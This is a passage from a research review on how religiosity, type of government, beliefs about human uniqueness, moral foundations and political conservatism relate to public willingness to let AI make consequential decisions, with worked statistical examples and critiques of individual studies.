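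Of the possible explanations, type of government has the most direct statistical support. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) used a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries from late 2024 and early 2025. They compared each country's average attitudes toward AI with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less, thought it less trustworthy and trusted it less. The index alone accounted for almost half of the variation in acceptance between countries. Acceptance was 0.133 points lower for each additional point on the index.

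That association shrank to 0.046 per point after Kiss and Rosa-García adjusted for gender, age, education, income per person and knowledge of AI. A five-point rise in the index, roughly the distance from a hybrid regime to a full democracy, would correspond to acceptance about a quarter of a point lower. The result for trust was no longer statistically significant. The pattern for acceptance remained when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the recent growth of AI. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people under opaque governments get used to decisions that nobody explains to them. Howell suggests that people may prefer an algorithm to inconsistent or corrupt officials.

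Neither analysis includes religion, so some of what they attribute to democracy or income might be due to religiosity. Equally, some of any link between national religiosity and attitudes to AI might be due to democracy or income. With 47 countries, a researcher can adjust for only a few characteristics before the estimates become unreliable, and income, age, education, democracy and religiosity are strongly correlated.

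The most informative countries are those that break the usual link between religiosity and democracy. China is authoritarian and, by Gallup's measure, one of the least religious countries, and its people were among the most willing to give AI a role. The United States is a democracy where 64 percent call religion important, and its people were among the most concerned. In both, attitudes match the type of government better than the level of religiosity. Brazil, which is democratic, very religious and very concerned, also fits this reading. India does not, because it is democratic and religious but among the least concerned.

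### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of using differences between countries or groups to infer differences between individuals. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. US states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the US. Immigrants had settled in states where literacy was already high.

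The same can happen with religion and AI. In this invented example, surveyors ask people in two countries whether they would let an AI system decide a benefit claim.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Religious share of the population | 80% | 20% |
| Willing, among religious people | 60% | 30% |
| Willing, among non-religious people | 70% | 40% |
| Willing, whole population | 62% | 38% |

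If country A is 80 percent religious, and 60 percent of its religious people and 70 percent of the rest are willing to delegate consequential decisions to AI, then 62 percent of its population is willing. If country B is 20 percent religious, and the corresponding figures are 30 and 40 percent, then 38 percent of its population is willing. Willingness is 24 points higher in the more religious country, even though religious people are 10 points less willing than the rest in both countries.

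Something other than individual religiosity makes people in country A, religious or not, more willing to delegate decisions to AI, perhaps confidence in its civil service or frustration with it. Religion narrows the gap between the two countries. If country A had the same share of religious people as country B and nothing else changed, 68 percent of its people would be willing instead of 62. A researcher who saw only the national totals would conclude that secularisation makes people warier of AI, when in this example it makes them more willing to delegate to it.

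Combining the two samples does not solve the problem. Suppose the surveyors interview 100 people in each country and pool the answers. Of the 100 religious people in the pooled sample, 54 are willing to delegate (48 from country A and 6 from country B). Of the 100 non-religious people, 46 are willing (14 from A and 32 from B). Religious people now appear 8 percentage points more willing, although they are less willing in each country. This affects any study that pools countries without adjusting for them, such as Webster and Ivanov's survey of attitudes to robots.

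Researchers can avoid the mistake by estimating the two relationships separately:

willingness = a + w × (person's religiosity − country's average religiosity) + b × (country's average religiosity) + other differences between countries and people

The coefficient w compares people within a country, and b compares countries. In the invented example, w is −10 points for being religious rather than non-religious, and b is +0.4 points for each additional percentage point of religious people in the country. Only w describes how religious individuals differ from others, and estimating it requires a survey that asks the same people about both religion and AI.

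In their *Supplemental Information*, Jackson and colleagues analysed a 2019–2020 Pew survey that asked 32,330 people in 20 countries how important religion was in their lives and whether AI and robots were good or bad for society. More religious people were slightly less favourable to AI and robots, with a correlation of −0.08. The link remained after the researchers allowed each country its own average level and adjusted for age, sex and attitudes to science and space travel. Within countries, therefore, more religious people were slightly less favourable to AI, whereas several very religious countries in the 35-country study leaned towards it. The two studies asked different questions in different years, but together their results on general attitudes resemble the hypothetical countries A and B.

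### Whether automation weakens religion

Jackson and colleagues argue that exposure to robots and AI makes people less religious, whereas the comparison so far has assumed that religion affects attitudes to AI. People turn to religion partly for practical help, for example when they pray during an illness or ask a shaman to predict the weather. If they believe that machines can solve such problems, they may pray less and attend fewer services, and their children and neighbours then see less devotion to imitate. Jackson and colleagues think automation reduces religious belief and practice more than earlier technology did because many people believe automation can exceed the limits of nature.

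They tested the idea with an experiment and four datasets covering more than 3 million people. The first dataset combined Gallup's religion question in 68 countries with yearly numbers of industrial robots. Religiosity fell by about 3 percent per decade between 2006 and 2019 in countries with many robots, but barely changed in countries with few. The second covered 110 US metropolitan areas, and religiosity fell by about the same amount where the number of robots grew fastest. Both results remained after adjustments for income and other characteristics, but they were only narrowly statistically significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04 for the main estimates (the usual limit is 0.05).

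A weakness of the robot measure is that it counts all the robots in a country, not robots per person, so India, with more than 200 times Denmark's population, scores higher. The main models adjust for population, but only for its relationship with the level of religiosity. A model in the supplement partly addresses this problem by also allowing population and the other controls to affect the trend in religiosity, and the association with robots persists.

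Patterns across countries may not hold for individuals, a problem known as the ecological fallacy, so Jackson and colleagues also followed people over time. Their data came from 69,021 people in New Zealand who took part in at least one wave of a survey that ran from 2009 to 2020. They used the importance of programming in a person's occupation as a stand-in for exposure to AI. Each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with 45 percent lower odds of believing in God (an odds ratio of 0.55). They describe this as being 45 percent less likely to believe, but the difference in likelihood is smaller.

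Most of that difference is between different people, and programmers may have been less religious before they chose their jobs. A better test is whether the same person's belief falls when their exposure rises. It did among the 5,542 people who answered at least six times, and the effect was statistically significant but very small (odds ratio 0.98). The proxy is also loose, since someone who wrote accounting software in 2010 may never have worked with AI.

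The fourth dataset came from 238 employees, mostly Muslims, at an Indonesian manufacturing plant that was introducing AI. Those who worked with it more were less religious a short time later (a correlation of −0.24), and a weaker association remained after adjusting for their initial religiosity. The employer decided who worked with AI, so the association is less likely to come from non-religious people choosing AI jobs. But the study lasted three weeks, and the researchers measured religiosity differently at the start and afterwards, so they did not directly observe anyone becoming less religious.

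The experiment is the strongest evidence about cause because participants were randomly assigned what to read. About half of 1,400 people read three short descriptions of advances in AI, such as ChatGPT, and the others read about scientific advances in similar fields. Participants then rated how much each advance raised or lowered their religious conviction. Those who read about AI gave ratings about 0.4 standard deviations lower, and the effect was concentrated among religious participants. They also associated AI less with the laws of nature, and in the statistical model this accounted for the whole difference in ratings.

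The study has two limitations. Participants reported how an advance affected their conviction, and people often judge such influences badly. A believer who finds ChatGPT unsettling might give a low rating but still pray as usual. The researchers also did not vary the association with the laws of nature, so the mediation result depends on the assumption that nothing else in the descriptions, such as the threat of job losses, affected both ratings.

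Jackson and colleagues themselves also acknowledge that automation may not displace religion as a source of moral guidance, since people generally dislike machines making moral decisions, and that factory machinery may affect religion less than software does. In the *Supplemental Information* they accept that some non-religious people choose careers in AI, but they do not think this explains all their results. An exploratory analysis of US internet searches from 2011 to 2020 found effects in both directions. Rising interest in AI preceded falling interest in prayer by about ten months, and rising interest in prayer preceded falling interest in AI by about seven.

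If automation does weaken religion, that partly explains the correlations in national surveys. People who use AI at work would become less religious and probably also more comfortable with AI, so surveys would find religious people warier of AI even if their faith had no influence on that attitude. The theory does less to explain the ranking of countries. It implies that highly automated countries should be more secular, and Japan, South Korea and Germany are. But Egypt and Saudi Arabia were among the countries most willing to give AI a role, even though they have few industrial robots.

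### The ISSP survey of 2024

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research teams from many countries ask the same questions, has produced data that could separate the two levels. ISSP's *Final Source Questionnaire 2024 Digital Societies I* (2023) asks people how comfortable they would feel "having a medical operation performed on you by a robot" and being driven in a driverless car, on a scale from 0 (totally uncomfortable) to 10 (totally comfortable). It also asks how worried they are that machines and AI will take over many human jobs in the next ten years. Countries could add optional questions, including how people would feel about having to communicate with an AI instead of a real person.

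Each country asks these questions together with a standard set of background questions, which it may adapt. In the Swiss version, FORS's *MOSAiCH 2024 Questionnaire* (2025), the background questions cover religion. A researcher can therefore compare religious and non-religious Swiss people on the same 0 to 10 scale, repeat the comparison in other countries, and check whether people in more religious countries are more comfortable on average. ISSP's standard set covers religious affiliation and attendance at services but not belief in God, so it only partly suits this purpose.

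ISSP's *News Archive* announced the first international data, covering 27 countries, in 2026. These include India, the Philippines, South Africa, Poland and the United States, as well as secular countries such as Sweden, Denmark and the Czech Republic. Published analyses of the AI questions by religion are hard to find so far. According to GESIS's *International Social Survey Programme*, the data archive normally follows the first release with a final one covering every country that carried out the survey.

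The 27 countries do not include China or any country with a Muslim majority, so of the four countries that Yankouskaya and colleagues place at the higher end, only India can be checked. The surgery question is closer to delegation than most, but it does not specify whether a surgeon supervises the robot, who decided that the patient needed the operation, or how well the robot performs compared with a human surgeon. A low score could therefore reflect doubts about the robot's skill as easily as a religious or moral objection.

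## Belief in human uniqueness, the image of God and playing God

A person may refuse an operation by a robot because they doubt its skill, or because they think no machine should have that role, however skilled it is. Religious teachings about human nature could strengthen either reason, so psychologists have asked whether belief in human uniqueness explains why some religious people are wary of AI. They have linked this belief to dislike of robots, and religiosity to fear of AI. It is much less clear whether such beliefs lead anyone to refuse a decision by an AI doctor or judge.

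### Ability and standing

Belief in human uniqueness can be about ability or standing. The belief about ability is that machines cannot do certain things that humans do, such as use language, reason about a moral problem or feel grief. The belief about standing is that humans have a worth or a place in the world that doesn't depend on what they can do. People who believe this usually hold that newborn babies and patients in a coma have this standing, although they cannot speak or reason. If standing doesn't depend on ability, a machine would not gain it by learning to speak or reason.

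The image of God, the Jewish and Christian teaching that God created humans in his own likeness, can support either belief. Augustine located the likeness in the human mind and Thomas Aquinas in the intellect, which gives their followers some reason to care whether a machine can think. But Aquinas also held that the intellect belongs to an immaterial soul, which no engineer could build. Other interpreters place the likeness in humans' relationship with God, or in the task of governing the earth on his behalf. In these interpretations, a machine's abilities don't matter, because only God could give it the relationship or the task. Churches draw on the teaching in their statements about AI and human dignity.

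AI's progress by late 2026 has undercut the belief that human abilities are unique. AI systems now hold long conversations in ordinary language, prove new mathematical theorems and complete software projects that would take a skilled person days. Whether machines can be conscious or have feelings is harder to settle, because a machine can describe grief convincingly whether or not it feels any. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants rated how likely it was that a computer could ever become conscious at 2.28 on average, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and how likely it was that one could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence at 2.62. Good enough answers to moral questions could persuade doubters that a computer had surpassed humans in moral intelligence, but would not show that it was conscious.

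The same progress is not evidence against the belief about standing, because that belief involves no prediction about what machines can do. Critics see this as a fault. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that giving humans a higher standing merely because of their species is a prejudice, which he calls speciesism. For research on delegation, though, whether people hold the belief matters more than whether it is justified.

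People who hold these beliefs should respond differently to evidence. A patient who refuses an AI diagnosis because she thinks software misses tumours should change her mind if she learns that it finds more of them than radiologists do, but a patient who thinks only another human should tell her she is dying has no reason to change hers.

### The Belief in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale

*Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale* (Giger, Piçarra and colleagues, 2024) presents a short questionnaire that measures how far people deny that robots could have human features. Respondents rate statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree), each beginning "Even if ultrasophisticated". The original six were that a robot will never be considered a human being, feel the same emotions as a human, use language in the same way as a human, have consciousness, or have morality,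 and that it will always be a mechanical imitation of a human.

Giger and colleagues tested the scale in seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants. In the first, with 204 people, answers to the six statements tended to rise and fall together, and a single underlying factor accounted for 53 percent of the variation. In the second, with 330 people, the one-factor model fitted poorly, mainly because answers to the statement that a robot will never be considered human overlapped too much with answers about emotions and imitation. Without that statement, a standard measure of misfit fell from 0.199 to 0.088; researchers usually want 0.08 or less. The other five studies used the five remaining statements.

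Those five statements mix ability with standing. Using language is an ability. The statement that a robot is a mechanical imitation comes closest to standing, because it concerns what the robot is, however well it performs. No performance can prove that a robot has emotions or consciousness, and "morality" could mean either behaving well or being answerable for one's behaviour. In the first study, respondents agreed most that a robot will never be considered human (6.58 on average) and least that it will never use language as humans do (4.48). Opinion was also most divided on the language statement.

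Two people can therefore get the same score for opposite reasons. For example, a religious woman who is impressed by chatbots could score the same as an engineer who has no religion and doubts that the technology will get much better.

| A robot will… | Religious woman | Sceptical engineer |
|---|---|---|
| never feel the same emotions | 6 | 5 |
| never use language in the same way | 1 | 7 |
| always be a mechanical imitation | 7 | 4 |
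| never have consciousness | 6 | 5 |
| never have morality | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the engineer uses a chatbot for a year and changes his answer on language from 7 to 2. His average falls to 4, a drop of about 0.7 standard deviations in Giger and colleagues' data. If many people did the same, a researcher comparing 2020 with 2026 would report that belief in human uniqueness had declined, although nobody had changed their mind about human standing. If religious people differ from others mainly on standing, including the language statement also weakens the correlation with religiosity, because it adds unrelated variation. Researchers could avoid both problems by reporting the statements separately.

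In the third study, which had 187 participants, belief in human uniqueness correlated weakly with religiosity (0.18). Religiosity was the average of four ratings: strength of belief, self-description, how closely respondents follow their religion's teachings, and how much they think those teachings should influence society. Given the sample size, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.04 and 0.32. Many people who strongly believe in human uniqueness are not religious.

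Belief in human uniqueness correlated more strongly than religiosity with attitudes to robots. Its correlation was −0.50 with favourable attitudes to robots that have human traits and −0.34 with favourable attitudes to interacting with robots. Religiosity correlated more strongly with attitudes to interaction (−0.28) than with attitudes to human traits (−0.20).

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much uniqueness belief mediates the link between religiosity and attitudes to robots. Among equally religious people, the association between uniqueness belief and favourable attitudes to interaction is about −0.30. Multiplying this by the 0.18 association between religiosity and uniqueness belief gives an indirect path of about −0.05, out of a total of −0.28. So even if religiosity causes the belief and the belief causes the attitude, the belief explains only about a fifth of religious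 respondents' reluctance to interact with robots. For robots with human traits, the indirect path is about −0.09 of −0.20, or roughly two fifths. Much of the link between religion and dislike of robots must have another source.

A high score does not necessarily mean hostility to robots. In the sixth study, people who habitually try to see things from others' point of view tended to believe more strongly in human uniqueness (a correlation of 0.31). Giger and colleagues suggest that such people use their own experience to imagine other minds, and that human experience is little help in imagining a robot's. In the seventh study, however, which had 63 participants, those with stronger uniqueness beliefs rated the development of robots with human features as less useful, less ethical and more dangerous.

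The samples are the main weakness. Giger and colleagues recruited mostly by asking participants to forward the survey to friends, and the average age ranged from 21 to 32 across the seven studies. The correlation with religiosity comes from one group of mostly young women who were not very religious on average (3.13 out of 7). It might be stronger or weaker in a sample that included older and more devout Portuguese people.

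### Anxiety in Chile and aversion to playing God in the United States

Aversion to playing God is moral discomfort at humans taking over powers that people think belong to God or nature. The psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young published a scale for it in 2019 and found that people who scored high judged science and technology more harshly. This aversion differs from belief in human uniqueness because it is an objection to what a machine's makers are doing. Someone can object to engineers creating a thinking machine without having any view on whether it can recognise pneumonia.

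*God or the Machine* (January 2026) reports two studies of religiosity and negative attitudes to AI. The first measured anxiety about AI in a representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and found that more religious respondents had more negative attitudes. A national sample from a historically Catholic country is a useful addition to the surveys of students and online volunteers.

In the second study, the researchers surveyed 411 religious Americans about whether they saw AI as a threat, using more refined measures of religiosity. They also tested three possible mediators. The first was moral progressivism, since more religious people may hold more traditional moral views and see AI as another change that threatens them. The second was the belief that God created humans in his image, which could make a thinking machine seem to intrude on a place God gave to humans. The third was aversion to playing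 God.

Higher religiosity was again associated with more negative attitudes. The researchers conclude that factors such as social identity and moral attitudes toward interfering with nature may shape the relationship. Aversion to playing God is one such attitude, so their tentative conclusion favours it as an explanation over belief in the image of God, which they do not mention there.

The sample may also have made it hard to detect any effect of belief in the image of God. Most religious Americans belong to traditions that teach it, so most of the 411 probably accepted it. If nearly everyone in a sample shares a belief, it can't explain why some of them fear AI more than others. The belief might still account for part of the difference between religious people and atheists, but a study of religious people alone cannot measure that. As in any single survey, the fear of AI may also have come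 first.

Both studies measured fear of AI rather than willingness to delegate, and Palm and colleagues' survey showed that greater worry need not mean less support. Aversion to playing God could also mislead researchers who do ask about delegation. Suppose a respondent thinks that only God may decide when a dying patient's life should end. She would reject letting either an AI system or a committee of doctors decide when to withdraw a ventilator. A survey that included only the AI question would count her as unwilling to delegate to AI, although she objects to any human or machine making the decision. Asking the same question about doctors would help distinguish her objection from an objection to AI in particular.

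### Monotheism and machines with minds

If religious people dislike AI because it threatens human uniqueness, a machine that seems to think and feel should disturb them more than one that only follows instructions. *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (Grundke, Appel and Stein, 2024) tested this in two experiments. Half the participants read that a robot called Ellix could think and feel by means of complex AI, and the other half read that it was a tool that only did what its programmers told it to. Participants then rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, and the average was their eeriness score, from 1 to 7.

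The first experiment had 391 German-speaking participants with an average age of 30, few of them religious. The second had 617 Americans, selected to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. They were 47 on average and somewhat more religious. Both groups found Ellix with a mind eerier, at 3.38 against 1.91 among the German speakers and 3.78 against 2.40 among the Americans.

Religiosity had a small effect in one sample and no detectable effect in the other. Among the German speakers, people one standard deviation more religious rated Ellix 0.28 points eerier. Among the Americans the figure was 0.06, with a plausible range from about −0.08 to 0.20, which rules out an effect as large as the German one. General dislike of robots predicted eeriness much better. Its correlation with eeriness was 0.43 in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second, compared with 0.15 and 0.05 for religiosity.

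Religious participants were not especially disturbed by a robot with a mind in either sample. This counts against the idea that their unease comes from a threat to human uniqueness. The more religious German speakers were uneasy about Ellix even when it was only a tool, so something else may be involved, such as general caution about new technology. But the experiments could have missed a small difference, and participants who think no machine can feel may have read the description of a feeling robot as fiction.

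Grundke and colleagues measured what they call monotheistic religiosity with a twelve-item scale that Bob Altemeyer and Bruce Hunsberger designed to measure religious fundamentalism. One item states that God has given humanity a complete and unfailing guide to salvation. The result is therefore about strict belief, and religious practice might be related to eeriness differently.

### Mind, soul and moral status

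Some psychologists ask people directly whether a machine has a soul. Fortuna, Gut and Wróblewski (2023), in *Hey Robot, the Mind Is Not Enough to Join the Moral Community!*, showed Polish speakers a photograph and description of Sophia, a humanoid robot. The analysis covered the 223 of 390 respondents who believed that both the mind and the soul exist. They distinguished the mind from the soul, as 78.5 percent thought that the soul exists after death, whereas 52 percent thought that the mind ceases to exist.

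Participants rated whether Sophia has a mind and whether it has a soul, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average was 2.20 for a mind and 1.20 for a soul. They also answered six questions about Sophia's moral status, meaning whether others owe it moral consideration, including whether it has a right to life and freedom and whether it should have human rights.

People who thought that Sophia had more of a mind also gave it higher moral status. In the statistical model, this link was entirely explained by their judgements that Sophia could feel, or that it could plan, remember and control itself. The link between soul and moral status did not depend on these capacities, so a soul worked much like standing rather than an ability. An impressive new AI system might convince people that a machine can plan and remember, but it's hard to see how it could convince them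 that it has a soul.

The evidence for the direct link is weak, because almost everyone gave Sophia the lowest rating for having a soul and the result depends on the few who did not. Respondents also gave all their ratings in one sitting, so their views on Sophia's rights may have influenced their answers about its soul.

In Łukaszewicz and Fortuna (2022), participants gave a cyborg, a person with technology built into their body, the same moral status as an ordinary human, and higher status than a chimpanzee, an algorithmic system or humanoid robots. Adding machinery to a person therefore didn't reduce their status in participants' eyes. But a cyborg is human and also has human abilities, so the comparison can't show which of these explains its status. A better test would add a human who has permanently lost the ability to reason.

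Related research examines anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are superior to other beings and may use them for human purposes. In one study, anthropocentrism correlated at 0.41 with belief that the soul exists and at 0.14 with belief that the mind exists. More religious and more conservative people also tend to be more anthropocentric. Anthropocentrism therefore seems to be more a belief about humans' standing than about their abilities.

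Moral status is different from authority to decide. A child has full moral status but would not be allowed to sentence a defendant. Most people accept the arithmetic of tax software, which has no moral status. Believing that a robot has no soul therefore doesn't settle whether it should decide a benefit claim.

### From dislike to refusal

Few studies appear to measure people's belief in human uniqueness and then offer them a real choice between a human's decision and an AI's. Mantello and colleagues asked students of different religions about AI managers but did not measure uniqueness beliefs. Giger and colleagues measured the beliefs but asked only about feelings and opinions. The closest evidence is Fortuna and Razmus's research on medical services. People with moderate or strong anthropocentric beliefs resisted algorithms that replaced the doctor, but resisted less when the doctor used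 the algorithm as a tool. This suggests that they object more to delegation than to AI itself. However, anthropocentrism is broader than belief in human uniqueness, because it also covers how humans may treat animals and nature.

Uniqueness can also mean what sets one person apart from others. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found in 2019 that people resist medical AI partly because they expect it to overlook what is distinctive about their own case. A patient could believe this without thinking that humanity has any special standing, and a system that visibly took her circumstances into account might persuade her to accept it.

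Dislike of humanlike robots may be a poor predictor of whether people refuse AI decisions, because most AI decision-makers don't look human. An AI doctor's decision may appear as a line on a scan report, and an AI judge's as a number on a screen. In Giger and colleagues' fifth study, 60 people watched a video of either a realistic android or Snackbot, a wheeled robot with a round head and a tray. People who believed more strongly in human uniqueness tended to feel more fear, disgust and similar emotions towards the android (a correlation of 0.49). For Snackbot, the correlation was 0.15 and not statistically significant. With only 30 people in each group, though, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

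The fourth study showed the same videos to 100 other people, who rated the robots on warmth (traits such as sincerity and kindness) and competence (traits such as intelligence and efficiency). Participants with stronger beliefs in human uniqueness rated the robots as less warm (a correlation of −0.34). Giger and colleagues write in their discussion that these participants also thought the robots less competent, but that correlation was weaker (−0.19) and not statistically significant. If people think machines lack warmth rather than competence, they may still trust one to read a scan and object only when it has to tell a family that the patient will not recover.

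Belief in human standing could even make people more willing to delegate some decisions. Someone who regards AI as a mechanical imitation of a human may see diagnostic software as an instrument like a thermometer, which can be accurate without being a person. The same person may refuse an AI judge because she thinks punishment should come only from someone who can answer for it before God or other people. Belief in human standing would then predict refusal of an AI judge but not of diagnostic software. A scale that combined attitudes to both, or a question about AI in general, would show little association with the belief.

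People who find robots creepy may still accept an AI diagnosis to avoid a long wait for a doctor. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) argues that resistance and openness to AI chatbots may coexist among religious people. Barna likewise found that the Christians most open to AI are often the most unsettled by it, so researchers who ask about unease could easily mistake willing users for people who would refuse.

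## Moral foundations and conservatism as predictors

Religious people share some moral concerns with political conservatives, and in many countries they are more conservative than average. A link between religion and unwillingness to let AI make decisions could therefore come from those concerns or from politics rather than from beliefs about God or human nature. Few studies have measured all of these together, and the best-known result on conservatism predates a large shift in American party opinion about AI.

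### The five foundations

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists have developed since 2004, holds that people judge right and wrong by several distinct concerns. Care is concern for those who suffer, and fairness is concern about cheating and unequal treatment. Loyalty is commitment to one's group, and authority is respect for rank and tradition. Purity combines disgust at what seems degrading with reverence for what seems sacred. Haidt and his colleagues call care and fairness "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they hold groups together.

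The standard questionnaire has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. Half ask how relevant something is to judging right and wrong, such as whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority. The other half ask how far respondents agree with statements, such as that all children need to learn respect for authority. Researchers add up or average the six answers for each foundation. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), a reference sample of 1,282 Norwegians averaged 27.0 for fairness, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for purity, on scales from 6 to 36.

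Liberals tend to score higher on care and fairness, and conservatives on the binding foundations of loyalty, authority and purity, according to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which cites research from 2009. Religion is another source of differences, according to *Alcohol and morality*, and devout people also tend to score higher on the binding foundations.

The main dispute is whether the foundations are separate. Some psychologists, including Kurt Gray, argue that people condemn impure acts because they think the acts harm someone, which would mean purity is not a separate concern. The Norwegian figures also give reason to doubt that the foundations are separate. Loyalty, authority and purity correlate with each other at 0.64 to 0.67, and random error in people's answers makes such correlations look weaker than they are. The usual correction divides the correlation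 by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. For authority and purity that is 0.65 / √(0.68 × 0.72), or about 0.93, so in Norway, at least, the people who value authority are nearly the same people who value purity.

### Why purity and authority could pull in opposite directions

People who score high on the purity foundation should be warier of AI decision-makers. Someone who regards the end of a life as sacred may feel that a machine has no place in deciding it. This objection is close to an aversion to playing God.

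People find uses of AI less acceptable when they seem unnatural. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Perceived risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability together predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in how acceptable the uses were. Because this result compares uses rather than people, it doesn't show that people who score high on purity reject more of them.

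People who score high on authority might be more willing to accept an AI's decision if a court or ministry has adopted the system, because they would be deferring to the institution. But they could also object that the software has taken a judge's rightful place.

People who value authority seem most likely to favour AI when it enforces rules that people have made. In one study in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants considered either enforcing moral rules or making moral decisions. The average preference for AI was 46.9 for enforcement and 34.5 for decisions. In the enforcement group, 35 percent mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18 percent in the decision group.

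If both predictions are right, the two effects could mask each other. Suppose that, with the other held constant, a one standard deviation increase in concern for purity lowers willingness to delegate by 0.2 standard deviations, and the same increase in respect for authority raises it by 0.2. If the two concerns correlate at 0.65, the correlation between purity and willingness is −0.2 + (0.65 × 0.2) = −0.07, and the correlation for authority is +0.07. A survey of 300 people would probably detect neither. A combined score for the binding foundations would show no association, so researchers need to enter purity and authority separately in the same model.

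### Studies that measure the foundations directly

Kim and Peng (2026) asked 614 Americans about AI in several areas of life. People who strongly valued social norms were more likely to accept AI in hiring, criminal sentencing and marketing, which fits the authority prediction. Those who thought AI made people vulnerable or excluded certain groups were less likely to accept it in hiring and sentencing. The conference abstract gives no coefficients, so the strength of these associations is unclear.

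Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, surveyed 610 people in Italy, starting with computer science students in Milan. The survey included the questionnaire's six authority items and questions on whether respondents would prefer an AI's judgement to a human's in a criminal case, a job interview and a credit assessment. Trust in automation was the main factor in deference to AI, while moral attitudes made a difference in ethically sensitive situations. The survey left out the purity items, so it can't show whether authority and purity work in opposite directions.

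For *Born to Fear the Machine?* (2025), Tan, He and colleagues gave the whole questionnaire to 324 adult twins in China. Those who valued authority more were more anxious about losing control of AI (a correlation of 0.23). Valuing authority had almost no correlation with fear of robots, worry about their effect on society or liking for them (all between −0.03 and 0.01). This counts mildly against the idea that respect for authority makes people comfortable with AI, though none of the scales measured views on who should make decisions. The published correlations cover only traits that appeared to be partly inherited, which excludes purity.

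Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, looked for moral foundations in the reasons people gave for their judgements of AI systems. Each of 197 US participants judged five of ten possible systems, and the ten included one that decides eligibility for government programmes. A language model classified their written reasons. People who appealed to fairness were slightly more supportive of developing the system (0.10 higher on a scale from −1 to 1). The estimates for purity (0.03) and authority (−0.11) were not statistically significant. The model found purity most often in reasons about a tool that suggests healthier food, so the label probably had little to do with the sacred.

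There is therefore very little direct evidence, and the purity prediction, though plausible, is almost untested. Two surveys, in the United States and Italy, relate moral foundations to acceptance of AI decisions, and the Chinese study concerns anxiety. Studies that use the same moral questionnaire and the same delegation question in several countries are hard to find.

### Conservatism and consequential AI in 2021

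Estimates for political conservatism are more precise. Castelo and Ward (2021) ran five online studies for *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*. In the first, 400 workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, rated how comfortable they would be relying on AI to diagnose diseases and drive cars. People one standard deviation more socially conservative were 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with AI diagnosis and 0.19 less comfortable with driverless cars, after adjusting for age, gender, education and income. On its own, conservatism explained 1 percent of the variation in comfort with diagnosis and 4 percent for cars.

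Castelo and Ward proposed that conservatives are less comfortable with AI because they see it as riskier. The link between conservatism and comfort with AI diagnosis shrank from −0.12 to −0.04 when they adjusted for perceived risk, and the link for cars almost disappeared. But participants rated risk and comfort in the same sitting, so the discomfort may have come first. Participants had also just read that AI might one day manipulate or hurt humans, a warning that the later studies left out.

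The second study tested whether the stakes matter. A separate group had rated 27 tasks by how consequential it was to do them well. Diagnosing diseases, hiring and firing employees and predicting reoffending ranked high, while recommending films and evaluating jokes ranked low. Among 417 other participants, more conservative people trusted AI slightly less with consequential tasks (a coefficient of −0.04). The link was not significant for the other tasks (−0.01). Even the first coefficient is tiny, and the analysis seems to treat each person's 27 answers as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

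The difference was clearer in the third study (502 participants), where conservatism predicted greater perceived risk when AI drove a car (0.27) but not when it recommended music (0.04). Perceived risk predicted lower trust (−0.61), so the path from conservatism through perceived risk to trust in a driverless car is about 0.27 × −0.61 = −0.16.

In their last two studies, Castelo and Ward tried to increase conservatives' support for AI by appealing to the binding foundations. In one, participants read either that AI in healthcare would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, a purity argument, or that it would make access fairer. Conservatives supported AI about equally after either argument (6.76 and 6.51, a difference that could easily be chance), but the study included only about 54 conservatives. Liberals supported AI less after the purity argument than after the fairness argument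 (7.07 against 7.90). In the other study, self-identified conservatives read an argument from purity, tradition and loyalty or one from fairness and care. Average support was 6.23 after the first argument and 6.26 after the second.

These results suggest that conservatives' wariness did not depend on which moral language advocates used. Purity may still matter, because a person can value it without connecting it to hospital software. Castelo and Ward also did not control for religion, so part of what they attribute to social conservatism may be due to religiosity.

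### Party opinion in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the gap had closed by June 2025, when 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were mainly concerned.

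In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats (The Next Web, 2026). The parties had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans' views had improved and Democrats had almost no favourable view left, according to the Axios Harris poll (The Washington Times, 2026). The newspaper notes that a new administration that favours AI and deregulation took office in between.

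A lasting conservative sensitivity to risk can't by itself explain a gap that closed within two years. People probably also take cues from their party and from whoever currently controls the technology. These polls cover party rather than social conservatism, and none includes a question about delegation, so social conservatives could still be more reluctant to let AI diagnose them. But the 2021 result no longer reliably predicts which Americans will refuse an AI decision.

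### Verdicts people already agree with

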